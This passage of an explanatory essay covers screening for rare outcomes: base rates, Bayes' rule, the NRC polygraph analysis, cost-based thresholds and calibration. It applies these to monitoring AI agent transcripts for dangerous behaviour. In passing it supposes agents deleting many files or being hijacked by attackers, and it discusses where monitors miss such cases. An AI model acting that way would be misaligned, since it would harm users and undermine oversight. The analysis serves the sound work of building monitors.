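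Relying on this assumption lost money in finance. *Cutting Edge introduction* (Carver) recalls that some derivatives markets before the financial crisis were based on models that join variables as the normal model does. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, had warned that several common beliefs about correlation hold only for normal and similarly shaped distributions. The danger in finance was underestimating how often extremes coincide. A screener who does the same can discard a useful measure, while one who overestimates it can trust a score whose top values are mostly noise.

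### When all the risk lies above a threshold

Risk may also stay flat over most of the range and jump at the top. Suppose half the cases above the 99th percentile of a measure have some yes-or-no outcome, and no case below it does. A count of the files an AI agent deletes might behave this way if ordinary work never involved deleting more than a few hundred. Of 100,000 cases, 1,000 lie above the 99th percentile and 500 of those have the outcome, so the base rate is 0.5%. If scores follow a bell curve, the cases with the outcome have an average score of 2.67, and the correlation is

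r = 2.67 × √(0.005/0.995) = 0.19

Yet flagging the top 1% catches every case with the outcome, at a precision of 50%.

The correlation is low largely because a yes-or-no outcome this rare can't correlate with a bell-shaped score at more than about 0.205. The shape of the relation also affects how well the score identifies cases. If the scores with and without the outcome formed two bell curves of equal width, with the same base rate and the same correlation of 0.19, flagging the top 1% would catch only 61% of the cases, at a precision of 30%.

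A study could easily miss such a relation. The correlation is exactly zero below the 99th percentile, because nobody there has the outcome. A pilot study of 200 cases would include only about two above that percentile. An analyst who trimmed the highest scores as outliers would remove every case with the outcome.

### Checking which pattern holds

The most direct check is to divide the cases into bands by score and calculate how common the outcome is in each band, with an interval for the uncertainty. Suppose a company examines 20,000 cases, of which the worst 200 count as high risk, and gets these invented results:

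| Score band | Cases | High-risk cases | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 50th to 90th percentile | 8,000 | 98 | 1.2% | 1.0% to 1.5% |
| 90th to 99th | 1,800 | 50 | 2.8% | 2.1% to 3.6% |
| 99th to 99.9th | 180 | 10 | 5.6% | 3.1% to 9.9% |
| Top 0.1% | 20 | 2 | 10% | 2.8% to 30% |

In the first three bands, risk rises steadily through the middle of the range, which rules out a threshold relation, and the rates are close to what the normal model predicts for r = 0.3. The model predicts 8.4% in the top band, where the company most needs to know the risk. But that band has only twenty cases, too few to distinguish 8.4% from risk that levels off at 5% or jumps to 25%.

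Fitting the normal model to all 20,000 cases would produce a much narrower interval for the top band, but almost all the extra precision would come from assuming that the pattern in the middle continues to the end. Estimates of tail dependence have the same difficulty because they use a finite threshold, such as the 95th or 99th percentile. *Non-linear dependences in finance* shows that in the Student t model these estimates exceed the true limit, and even the normal model, whose limit is zero, gives 14% at the 95th percentile when r = 0.3.

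To estimate a rate of 8.4% to within 3 percentage points, the company would need to examine about 330 cases from the top 0.1% band. That means scoring about 330,000 cases, which takes little effort if a program does it. The company could then examine every case in the top band and only a random sample from each of the others.

### Better prediction or more reviewers

A company that finds too few of its worst cases can improve the measure or examine more cases. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compared these options for public agencies that want to find the people in greatest need. They used the bivariate normal model and judged a system by its detection rate, the share of the worst-off it reaches. Their prediction-access ratio is the gain from screening slightly more of the population divided by the gain from an equal increase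 in R². An agency should expand screening if this ratio is higher than the cost of expansion divided by the cost of better prediction, and otherwise improve the prediction.

Better prediction helps most when R² is near 0 or near 1. Near 0, screening is little better than a lottery, so even a slightly informative measure adds a lot. Near 1, if the agency can screen exactly as many people as are in need, further improvement removes the last few errors. Between these extremes, expanding screening capacity usually helps more than improving prediction at the same cost. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove this for R² between 0.15 and 0.85, provided that the group in need makes up between 3% and 50% of the population and the agency screens no more people than that group contains.

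They tested the theory on German records covering 274,515 jobseekers. Their best model had an R² of 0.15, equivalent to a correlation of 0.39, which they describe as typical of attempts to predict people's lives. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells reached 28% of these cases, and screening a quarter of jobseekers reached 56%. The employment service would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers to reach three quarters of the cases. As the theory predicted, increasing screening capacity helped more than an equal increase in R². A decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper reached only 1 to 8% fewer of the people at risk than the complex model, so an agency could use the tree and spend the savings on caseworkers.

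A measure with r = 0.3 has an R² of 0.09, and a 1% outcome is rarer than their proof covers, but the same calculation still favours adding capacity over improving the measure. In a population of 100,000, examining the top 1% by score finds 56 of the 1,000 worst cases, and examining the top 2% finds 95. The company would have to raise the correlation from 0.3 to about 0.42, roughly doubling R², to find 95 without examining more cases. However, examining an extra 1% of the population takes twice as many reviewers, so the comparison depends heavily on what each option costs.

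The study also assumes that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of job training, but less so for a security investigation, which puts extra people under suspicion when nearly all of them have done nothing wrong.

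## How the base rate determines the share of flags that are true

The share of flagged cases that turn out to be harmless depends on the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the base rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the three. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

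The number of flagged dangerous transcripts is the number of dangerous transcripts times the detection rate, and the number of flagged harmless transcripts is the number of harmless transcripts times the false-positive rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the formula. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as likely a dangerous transcript is to get a flag as a harmless one.

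For measure A at a 5% false-positive rate, the likelihood ratio is 91%/5%, or about 18. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds before a flag are 1:999. A flag raises them to about 18:999, or 1 dangerous transcript for every 55 harmless ones, which is the precision of 1.8% in the first worked example. If the company screened other sets of 100,000 transcripts with the same measure and the same threshold, it would get these results:

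| Base rate | Odds before a flag | Dangerous flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1:9 | 9,120 | 4,500 | 67% | 7 |
| 1% | 1:99 | 912 | 4,950 | 16% | 16 |
| 0.1% | 1:999 | 91 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 18 |
| 0.01% | 1:9,999 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.18% | 18 |

The number of false flags barely changes from row to row, because nearly all the transcripts in every row are harmless and 5% of harmless transcripts score above the threshold. The number of true flags falls a thousandfold. True and false flags are equally common at a base rate of about 5%. Well below that, precision falls almost in proportion to the base rate.

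Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, used a similar comparison to explain rapid coronavirus tests (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026, *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*). The test detected 80% of infections and wrongly flagged 2% of uninfected people. When 10% of the people tested were infected, 82% of positive results were correct, but that share fell to 2% when only 5 in 10,000 were infected.

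### Why people misjudge precision

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave 553 American primary care practitioners, about nine in ten of them doctors, a question very like the measure A example. The practitioners had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive has a disease, given that the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test detects every case and has a 5% false-positive rate. Their median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%, because about 50 healthy people test positive for each sick person who does. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports that 414 family doctors in Istanbul also put the answer to a similar question at 95%.

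The usual explanation is the inverse fallacy, in which people mistake the probability of a flag given danger for the probability of danger given a flag. They read "91% of dangerous transcripts get a flag" as "91% of flagged transcripts are dangerous". *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites an older survey in which 95 of 100 physicians estimated that a woman with a positive mammogram had a 70–80% chance of cancer. The correct figure was 7.8%, and their estimate was close to the test's detection rate. The American practitioners seem to have inverted the false positive rate instead. The test in their question detected 100% of cases, so inverting the detection rate would have given 100%. An answer of 95% comes from reading "5% of healthy people test positive" as "5% of people who test positive are healthy".

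If people really do answer with the inverse probability, the chances they give for a transcript being dangerous and being harmless may not add up to 100%. Someone who made this mistake with measure A would give a flagged transcript a 91% chance of being dangerous and a 5% chance of being harmless, a total of only 96%. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* reports that Villejoubert and Mandel found this pattern. People's paired answers added up to less than 100% when the two inverse probabilities did, and to more than 100% when the inverse probabilities did.

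*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* found, however, that neither the inverse fallacy nor neglect of the base rate fully explained radiologists' errors in interpreting computer-aided detection. In the clinical cases that Morgan and colleagues used, practitioners went wrong mainly by starting from a base rate that was far too high. For a man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating, their median estimate of the chance of a urinary infection before any test was 20%, against 1% at most in the medical literature. They then adjusted for a positive culture by about the right factor, a median likelihood ratio of 9, but their median estimate after the test was 80%, when the evidence supported no more than about 8%. Seven in ten said they would prescribe antibiotics. A company that overestimated how often its agents misbehave would likewise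 put too much trust in each flag, even if it knew exactly how good its measure was.

The share of flags that are true is easier to calculate from counts than from percentages. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* states a version of the mammogram problem in counts. Of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer and 80 of those test positive, while 950 of the 9,900 without cancer also test positive. The share of positive results that are true is 80 divided by 1,030. A meta-analysis of 35 studies, cited in the same article, found that about 24% of people solve such problems when given counts, compared with 4% when given percentages. The counts must all come from one population. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* defines these "natural frequencies" as counts that preserve base rates. Saying that 91 in 100 dangerous transcripts and 5 in 100 harmless ones get a flag doesn't give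 natural frequencies, because it leaves out how many transcripts of each kind there are.

Even when the figures are given as counts, about three quarters of people get the answer wrong. Medical training doesn't seem to help much. In a small study by Hefter and colleagues, which used percentages, 30 physicians did not do significantly better than 56 students on a score that combined correctness with confidence. Both groups' average scores were negative, so confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones. Printing the calculated precision beside the flag is safer than expecting a reviewer to work it out.

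### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known analysis of this problem in security screening is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses the record to judge whether the person is lying. Police use it on suspects in a particular crime. The US Department of Energy also used it to screen staff at its laboratories, where no particular person was under suspicion. The council asked whether a test that works fairly well for the police would also work for the department.

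Its main tool was the false positive index, the number of innocent people the test flags for each guilty person it flags. The index is the odds after a flag turned upside down:

false positive index = ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (false-positive rate / detection rate)

Precision is 1/(1 + index), so an index of 4 means that one flag in five is true.

The council imagined giving the same test to two groups of 10,000 people. One consists of criminal suspects, half of them guilty. The other consists of laboratory employees, 10 of whom are spies. The test has an AUROC of 0.90, equivalent to a separation of about 1.8, which puts it between measures B and A. The council worked out the results at three thresholds:

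| Share of guilty people caught | Suspects flagged: guilty / innocent | Precision | Employees flagged: spies / innocent | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,000 / 800 | 83% | 8 / 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2,500 / 170 | 94% | 5 / 340 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1,000 / 19 | 98% | 2 / 39 | 5% |

In the laboratories, at least 95% of the test's flags would be wrong. A detective might reasonably trust the same test after seeing 83% to 98% of its flags prove correct at the same thresholds. To find 8 of the 10 spies, the department would have to investigate 1,606 people. With the strictest threshold it would investigate only 41, but 8 spies would pass the test.

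Passing the test is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. At the middle threshold, 5 of the 9,655 employees who pass are spies, so passing lowers an employee's chance of being one from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,900. Yet the National Research Council believed, from its discussions with officials, that many people in counterintelligence regarded an employee who passed as "cleared".

The council then varied the base rate, the accuracy of the test and the threshold. These are its values for the false positive index when the test catches half of the guilty:

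| Base rate | AUROC 0.90 | AUROC 0.80 | AUROC 0.70 | AUROC 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70 | 232 | 411 | 545 |
| 1% | 7.0 | 23 | 41 | 54 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The index falls by a factor of about 1,000 from the top row of a column to the bottom. Along a row, it rises by a factor of about 8 from a fairly good test to one not much better than chance. Changing the threshold has an effect similar in size to changing the test. With an AUROC of 0.80 and a base rate of 0.1%, the National Research Council gives an index of 452 if the test catches 80% of the guilty and 104 if it catches 20%. It concluded that the base rate is "by far the most important" of the three factors.

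That ranking depends on the range of accuracies the council considered, which was sensible for polygraphs but went no higher than 0.90. Measure A has an AUROC of 0.98. If its threshold were set to catch half of the dangerous transcripts, its index at a base rate of 0.1% would be 2.7, compared with 70 for the council's best test. A much more accurate measure can therefore offset a good deal of the effect of a low base rate, though the council expected no technique to replace the polygraph for screening in the near term.

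The calculations use the same model as the invented example, two bell curves of equal width. The National Research Council chose it for simplicity and warned readers not to take the figures literally, although it thought any credible curve for a polygraph would give figures of the same order of magnitude. The assumed accuracy of 0.90 was deliberately generous. All 57 studies that the council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and it judged that they almost certainly overstated the polygraph's accuracy in practice, particularly in screening. The base rate of 1 in 1,000 was a guess. The council mentions one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, every index in the top row would be ten times higher.

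The National Research Council also discussed a proposal to test only the FBI staff who could do the most harm. A commission under William Webster, a former FBI director, had claimed that this would minimise the risk of false positives. The council replied that it would reduce the number of false positives but not the chance that any one positive result is false. That is true only if spies are as rare in the smaller group as in the whole staff. If foreign services concentrate on recruiting people with the best access, the base rate in that group is higher, and so is the share of positive results that are true. The council accepted that screening might be more worthwhile in groups with a higher base rate, such as the detainees captured in Afghanistan in 2001, some of whom were probably members of al-Qaeda.

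### What AUROC and accuracy leave out

The council's test has an AUROC of 0.90 in both groups, but its precision ranges from 0.5% to 98% across the two groups and three thresholds. AUROC does not depend on the base rate or the threshold.

Accuracy, the share of people whom the test classifies correctly, depends on the base rate, but in an unhelpful way. As the threshold gets stricter, accuracy falls from 82% to 73% and then 60% among the suspects, while it rises from 84% to 97% and then 99.5% among the employees. The strictest threshold is the most accurate for employees even though it misses 8 of the 10 spies.

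Two measures with the same AUROC can also differ greatly in precision at the strict thresholds that rare outcomes require, so a buyer needs more than the AUROC to compare them. Suppose two measures each have an AUROC of 0.90. The first fits the usual model. The second's scores are twice as spread out for dangerous transcripts as for harmless ones, perhaps because some attacks are blatant and others subtle. If the company sets each threshold to catch 50 of the 100 dangerous transcripts, the first measure also flags about 3,500 harmless ones, and its precision is 1.4%. The second flags about 210 harmless ones, and its precision is 19%.

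### The false-positive rate that a chosen precision allows

A screener who knows roughly how rare the outcome is can turn Bayes' rule round and ask how low the false-positive rate must be:

highest false-positive rate = base rate × detection rate × (1 − precision) / ((1 − base rate) × precision)

For at least half of the flags to be true, false flags can't outnumber true ones, so the false-positive rate can be at most about the base rate times the detection rate. With 100 dangerous transcripts in 100,000 and a detection rate of 91%, the screen catches 91 dangerous transcripts and can raise at most 91 false flags, a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. The 5% rate in the worked example is about 55 times that limit.

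Measure A can't reach that limit and still detect 91%, because a stricter threshold also loses dangerous transcripts. To find out what it can do, we have to move the threshold until the false-positive rate and the detection rate satisfy the formula together:

| Precision wanted | Limit at 91% detection | Dangerous flagged by A at that precision, of 100 | Harmless flagged by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82% | 69 | 620 |
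| 50% | 0.09% | 35 | 35 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 11 | 1 |

If the company requires half of its flags to be true, measure A will miss 65 of the 100 dangerous transcripts, even though it rates above "good" on the scale Hingorani proposed. False-positive rates this low are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.09%, the company would need to run the measure on about 3,300 harmless transcripts without any false flags.

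### What a flag is worth when most flags are false

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calls a screening test for mild cognitive impairment "clearly useless" because most of its positive results are false. The condition affects about 1% of the population, and the test detects 80% of cases at a 5% false-positive rate. If 10,000 people take the test, 575 test positive, and 495 of those are healthy.

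Colquhoun's arithmetic is right, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. Someone who tests positive is 14 times as likely to have the condition as a person picked at random, and the 575 people who test positive include 80 of the 100 who have it. Whether the test is useful depends on what can be done after a positive result. Colquhoun mentions that there are no useful treatments, which is a better argument against this screening programme than its low precision. If there were a good treatment and a cheap, reliable second test, screening would reduce the number of people given the second test from 10,000 to 575.

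The same goes for measure A, whose flags have a precision of only 1.8% but a lift of 18. In the first table of this section, the lift rises from 7 to 18 as the outcome gets rarer, even though precision falls from 67% to 0.18%. The lift is lowest at a base rate of 10% because precision can't exceed 100%, which limits the lift there to 10. When danger is very rare, the lift almost equals the likelihood ratio.

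A high lift alone does not make a screen good. At the council's strictest threshold, a flagged employee is 49 times as likely as the average employee to be a spy, but the test misses most spies. The work per spy found also grows as the base rate falls. At a base rate of 0.01%, the analyst reads about 5,000 transcripts to find 9 spies.

The National Research Council accepted that doctors often screen with imperfect tests, though only occasionally for very rare conditions. When they screen for a rare condition, either the test is far more accurate than the polygraph appears to be, or a better follow-up test exists for people who test positive. No such follow-up test exists for spying. If agencies used the polygraph for screening at all, the council wanted them to treat a positive result only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. An analyst who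 opens a harmless transcript can usually see that it is harmless, but an employee suspected of spying may have no way to settle the matter. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers concerned were in effect suspended, some for years.

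## Choosing a threshold from costs, benefits and review capacity

A false flag in transcript screening takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but in employee screening it can end an innocent person's career. A threshold that suits one screen may therefore be wrong for the other, even if the base rate and the quality of the measure are the same. The best-known early standard for judging a test is based only on the number of correct decisions, so it treats all errors as equally serious. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. They complained that published studies almost never reported base rates, so readers could seldom tell whether a test met this standard.

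### When flagging nobody makes the fewest errors

In the running example, a company that flags nothing makes 100 errors, one for each dangerous transcript it misses. If it uses measure A with a 5% false-positive rate, it makes 4,995 false flags and misses 9 dangerous transcripts, for a total of 5,004 errors. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it still makes 154. It makes fewer errors than with no screening only if the threshold is extremely strict. At the best threshold, 3.8 standard deviations above the harmless mean, it catches 21 dangerous transcripts, misses 79 and flags 7 harmless ones, for a total of 86 errors. With measure B, no threshold gives noticeably fewer errors than flagging nothing.

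Compared with flagging nothing, flagging a dangerous transcript removes one error and flagging a harmless one adds one. Screening therefore reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the flagged transcripts are dangerous. Westbury (2010), in *Bayes' Rule for Clinicians*, works through the algebra that Meehl and Rosen only alluded to.

*Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016) gives an example with real data from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. When 16% of the people tested had the condition, a cut-off of 90 on one of the MMPI's scales flagged everyone who had it. But it also flagged about a third of everyone else, so it classified only 74% of people correctly. Assuming that nobody had the condition would have been right for about 84%. When 45% had the condition, the same cut-off classified about 82% of people correctly, compared with 55% for assuming that nobody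 had it.

The problem also arises when most people have the outcome. In *Predictive validities* (2009), a university admissions test with a correlation of 0.15 makes more errors than admitting everyone once 60% of applicants are qualified, though the paper describes the alternative as random admission. Admitting everyone would be right for 60% of applicants, but few universities have room to do it. If a university can take only a fifth of its applicants, this test gives the right decision for about 47% of all applicants, compared with 44% for a random draw. A weak test can therefore be worth using when the number of places is fixed, even if it fails Meehl and Rosen's standard.

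### Weighing a catch against a false alarm

The main objection to counting errors is that it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which they seldom are. The MMPI scale found every case but still produced more errors than assuming that nobody had the condition. A clinic that cares much more about missing patients than about retesting healthy people would choose the scale.

Let b be the benefit of flagging a dangerous case, compared with leaving it alone, and c the cost of flagging a harmless one. If the probability that a particular case is dangerous is P, flagging it gains b with probability P and loses c with probability 1 − P. On average, flagging is worthwhile when

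P × b > (1 − P) × c

which rearranges to

P > c/(b + c)

If b and c are equal, the cut-off is 50%, the same as the error-counting standard. If catching a dangerous transcript is 100 times as important as avoiding reading a harmless one, the cut-off is 1/101, or about 1%.

To turn this probability into a threshold on the score, we need the odds form of Bayes' rule and the two bell curves. At a score of z, the likelihood ratio is e^(dz − d²/2). If p is the base rate, the best threshold is

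z = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p × c/b)/d

With b = 100c and a base rate of 0.1%, the best threshold for measure A is 2.27. At that threshold, A catches 77 of the 100 dangerous transcripts, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. The best threshold for measure B is 4.14. Only about two of the 100,000 transcripts would reach it, and both would almost certainly be harmless.

The next table gives the net benefit at several thresholds, in units of c, so that each catch counts as 100 and each false flag as −1:

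| False-positive rate | Harmless flagged | Dangerous flagged by A | Net benefit of A | Dangerous flagged by B | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | 96 | −400 | 25 | −7,500 |
| 5% | 4,995 | 91 | 4,100 | 15 | −3,500 |
| 1.2% | 1,168 | 77 | 6,500 | 5 | −700 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 46 | 4,500 | fewer than 1 | −40 |

At A's best threshold, only 6% of flags are true, which might discourage reviewers. If the company tightened the threshold to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision would rise to about 32%, but detection would fall to 46% and the company would lose about 2,000 units of benefit. The same change barely helps B, whose precision stays under 1%. A dangerous transcript is 118 times as likely as a harmless one to score exactly at the stricter threshold on A, but only 5 times as likely on B.

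The 1% cut-off applies to each transcript, not to the average of all those flagged. If the company kept lowering A's threshold until overall precision fell to 1%, it would flag about 9,500 harmless transcripts and 95 dangerous ones, and the cost of the false flags would cancel the benefit of the catches. The last transcripts added would each have far less than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

### How the best threshold changes with the cost ratio

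The verdict on a weak measure depends heavily on the ratio of b to c. With the base rate still at 0.1%, the best thresholds give these results:

| Benefit of a catch ÷ cost of a false flag | Flag if the chance of danger exceeds | A flags: dangerous / harmless | B flags: dangerous / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 21 / 7 | 0 / 0 |
| 10 | 9% | 49 / 120 | 0 / 0 |
| 100 | 1% | 77 / 1,168 | fewer than 1 / 2 |
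| 1,000 | 0.1% | 93 / 6,674 | 62 / 38,170 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 99 / 23,180 | 100 / 99,880 |

Measure B is useful only when the ratio is near 1,000, while measure A is useful over a much wider range. When false flags are relatively harmful, no B score makes danger likely enough to justify a flag. When they do extremely little harm by comparison, no B score makes danger unlikely enough to justify leaving a transcript unread, so the company should read them all.

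If the company found a check that was as reliable as its analysts at a tenth of the cost, the ratio would rise from 100 to 1,000. Measure B, though itself unchanged, would then flag 38,000 transcripts instead of two and catch 62 of the 100 dangerous ones.

The company may not know its costs, but screening with A at a 5% false-positive rate implies that one catch is worth about 650 false flags. The same calculation works for the polygraph test with an AUROC of 0.90 and 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A threshold that catches 80% of spies makes sense only if catching one is worth putting nearly 900 innocent people under suspicion. For a threshold that catches 20%, the number is about 42. Officials who can't put a value on catching a spy may still be able to judge whether it justifies suspecting 900 innocent people.

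The National Research Council weighed harms in this way but declined to put numbers on them. It argued that there is no scientific basis for measuring staff morale and national security on one scale, and that well-informed people may disagree about how much each matters. It noted that rejecting an applicant usually does less harm than losing a trained scientist, and that turning away a baggage screener does less harm than turning away a nuclear physicist. The council favoured a "suspicious" threshold, one that catches most of the guilty, where false positives do little harm or an undetected spy could do great damage.

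Sometimes an experiment can measure both the benefit of intervening when something is wrong and the harm of intervening when nothing is. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) studied four small language models solving mathematics problems step by step. Theron inserted a marker of 10% confidence after a step, which often made the model reconsider. After a wrong step, the marker helped some attempts recover, but after a sound step, it led some to abandon correct reasoning. If b is the gain on wrong steps and c is the loss on sound steps, a monitor that triggers the marker would do more good than harm only if its precision exceeded c/(b + c).

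When the instructions also told the models to recheck their work at low confidence, the marker raised Mistral-7B's success rate by 2.5 percentage points after wrong steps and lowered it by 11 points after sound ones. At least 81% or so of the steps a monitor flagged would therefore have to be wrong for the gains to outweigh the losses. For Phi-4, which gained 35 points after wrong steps, the threshold was about 21%, although the loss on sound steps was too small to distinguish from chance in that sample. A monitor whose flags were right half the time could therefore help Phi-4 and harm Mistral-7B.

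### Reviewing the highest scores when capacity is fixed

Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewers, so they can't choose how many cases to examine, at least in the short run. If they have time for k cases, they can rank all the cases by score and examine the top k, without estimating the base rate, the benefit or the cost. As long as a higher score means a higher chance of danger and all dangerous cases are about equally serious, no other way of choosing k cases from the same scores will find more dangerous cases on average.

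| Transcripts reviewed | Dangerous found with A | Dangerous found with B | Found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | fewer than 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 4 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 91 | 15 | 5 |

Measure B can be useful for directing existing analysts even when it doesn't justify hiring them. At b = 100c, the cost rule implied that the company should not use B. But once the company has paid analysts to read 1,000 transcripts, a false flag adds no expense and only takes the place of another transcript they could have read. Using B to choose the transcripts is then better than choosing them at random, because it finds 4 dangerous ones instead of 1.

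The cost rule still helps to decide whether k is the right size. With A and k = 1,000, the last transcript on the list has about a 1.3% chance of being dangerous. That is above the 1% cut-off, so the company would gain by reading a few hundred more.

A fixed k also works badly when the base rate changes. Suppose an attacker finds a new way to hijack the company's agents, and the number of dangerous transcripts rises from 100 to 1,000. If the analysts still read the top 1,000 by measure A, they will find about 630 of them. A fixed threshold, set earlier to flag 1,000 transcripts, would now flag about 1,660, of which 740 are dangerous, but the analysts would have two thirds more to read that day. On quiet days, analysts using a fixed k will read 1,000 transcripts even if none of them looks suspicious. A company could combine the two methods by reading everything above a threshold and, if time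 remains, continuing down the list.

### Lenient thresholds and deterrence

An organisation may also set a threshold so strict that it seldom accuses anyone. The National Research Council called this a "friendly" threshold and thought that several American agencies, including the Department of Energy, used one for the polygraph. The Department of Defense reported that 290 people, about 3%, gave significant responses or disclosed something substantive in 8,784 counterintelligence examinations. After the FBI agent Robert Hanssen was found to be a spy, the bureau tested about 700 staff, and fewer than 1% had results it could not resolve.

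The argument for a friendly threshold is that a test can be useful even if it catches no one. A would-be spy may decide against spying, or against applying for the job, because the test might expose him, and some people confess to wrongdoing during the examination. The cost rule omits these benefits because it counts only the benefit of each catch. The council thought deterrence likely but was struck by the lack of evidence on what strengthens or weakens it. It expected deterrence to be stronger when people are unsure where the threshold is, and to weaken considerably if people learned that nobody fails. An agency could maintain some uncertainty by investigating a fair number of people further while judging almost none of them deceptive.

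A friendly threshold offers little protection against a spy whom the test neither deters nor prompts to confess. The council judged that Hanssen would probably have passed even if he had taken such a test three times in 15 years of spying. The bell-curve model supports that judgement. If the test has an AUROC of 0.80 and flags 1% of innocent staff, it catches a spy about 13% of the time, and three independent tests would all miss him about 66% of the time. With an AUROC of 0.90, which the council considered unrealistic, all three would still miss him about a third of the time. Repeated tests of the same person are unlikely to be fully independent, so his real chance of passing all three would be higher.

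The main danger is a false sense of security. If managers believe that everyone who passed is loyal, they may relax access controls or ignore odd behaviour, and a spy can then do more damage than if there had been no test. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees. It approved of a separate commission's proposal to make espionage at the Energy Department's laboratories harder by other means, because a missed spy does less harm when security depends less on the screen.

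### Suicide-risk prediction and the cost of the response

In suicide prediction, the outcome is rare and a missed case is extremely serious. Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* used suicide prediction in 1954, a year before the paper with Meehl, to illustrate the limits of predicting any infrequent event.

Suppose that 100 in 100,000 patients die by suicide in a year, and that a model flags half of them along with 5% of the other patients. The flagged group then makes up about 5% of all patients but accounts for half of the deaths. Its members have ten times the average risk, but only about 1 in 100 of them dies by suicide during the year.

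Whether such figures justify acting on a prediction depends on the costs and benefits of the action. Vrieze illustrates this with invented costs for patients who have worsening suicidal thoughts and a plan but deny any intention to act. About 1% of them will die by suicide. Suppose an unnecessary hospital stay costs 100 units and a suicide that a stay would have prevented costs 225. The expected cost per patient is then 99 units if the clinic hospitalises all of them and 2.25 if it hospitalises none, so it should not hospitalise them. If an unnecessary stay instead costs 1 unit and a preventable suicide 1,000, the expected costs are 0.99 and 10, so the clinic should hospitalise them. The probability of suicide above which hospitalising has the lower expected cost falls from 31% to 0.1%, while the patients' risk stays the same.

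Any real hospital stay has a higher cost than in the second version, since patients can lose their liberty, their income and sometimes their trust in doctors. A phone call or an earlier appointment might have a cost that low, but it may also prevent fewer deaths. This matters because b is the benefit of the response, which can be much smaller than the harm of the outcome. If a call has a cost of 1 unit and prevents one in 20 of the suicides that would otherwise occur, b is about 50 rather than 1,000, and the cut-off rises to about 2%. Calling every patient with a 1% risk would then no longer be worthwhile, but calling those whom a reasonably good measure placed above 2% would be.

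The US Department of Veterans Affairs' REACH VET programme uses a statistical model to identify the 0.1% of patients at highest predicted risk of suicide. Clinicians then review each patient's care and contact them. If this contact reduced suicide attempts, even without a measurable effect on deaths, that might well justify such a mild response, but it would be a poor argument for compulsory treatment.

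Combining measures can help reduce false alarms, but when cases are rare, even a small false-positive rate can make most flags false. In *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, Vanderplas and Vanderplas argue that this problem is limited to predictions from a single index. Their example is a rule combining three variables that identifies 70% of the cases and flags none of the non-cases, at a base rate of 100 in 100,000. This result depends on a false-positive rate of exactly zero. If the rate were 0.1%, the rule would flag 70 cases and about 100 non-cases per 100,000 people.

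### Calibrating a threshold

Choosing a false-positive rate is easier than finding the score that produces it. The usual method is to run the measure on cases known to be harmless and see how many fall above each possible threshold. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless cases is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for f of about

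3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 harmless transcripts without a single false alarm. If there is one false alarm it needs about 4,700, and if there are five, about 10,500.

These numbers apply only if the company fixed the threshold before looking at the transcripts. If it tries many thresholds on the same 3,000 transcripts and keeps the loosest one that raises no alarm, it has fitted the threshold to them, and the limit may not hold unless it uses a method that accounts for the search. The transcripts also have to be independent. Three thousand runs of the same ten tasks contain much less information than one run each of 3,000 different tasks.

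*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of setting a threshold with a stated guarantee. While a language model is writing, a second model, the verifier, repeatedly estimates the probability that the output is safe. A monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below the threshold. A long answer gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm, so Schirmer and colleagues count errors per complete output rather than per step.

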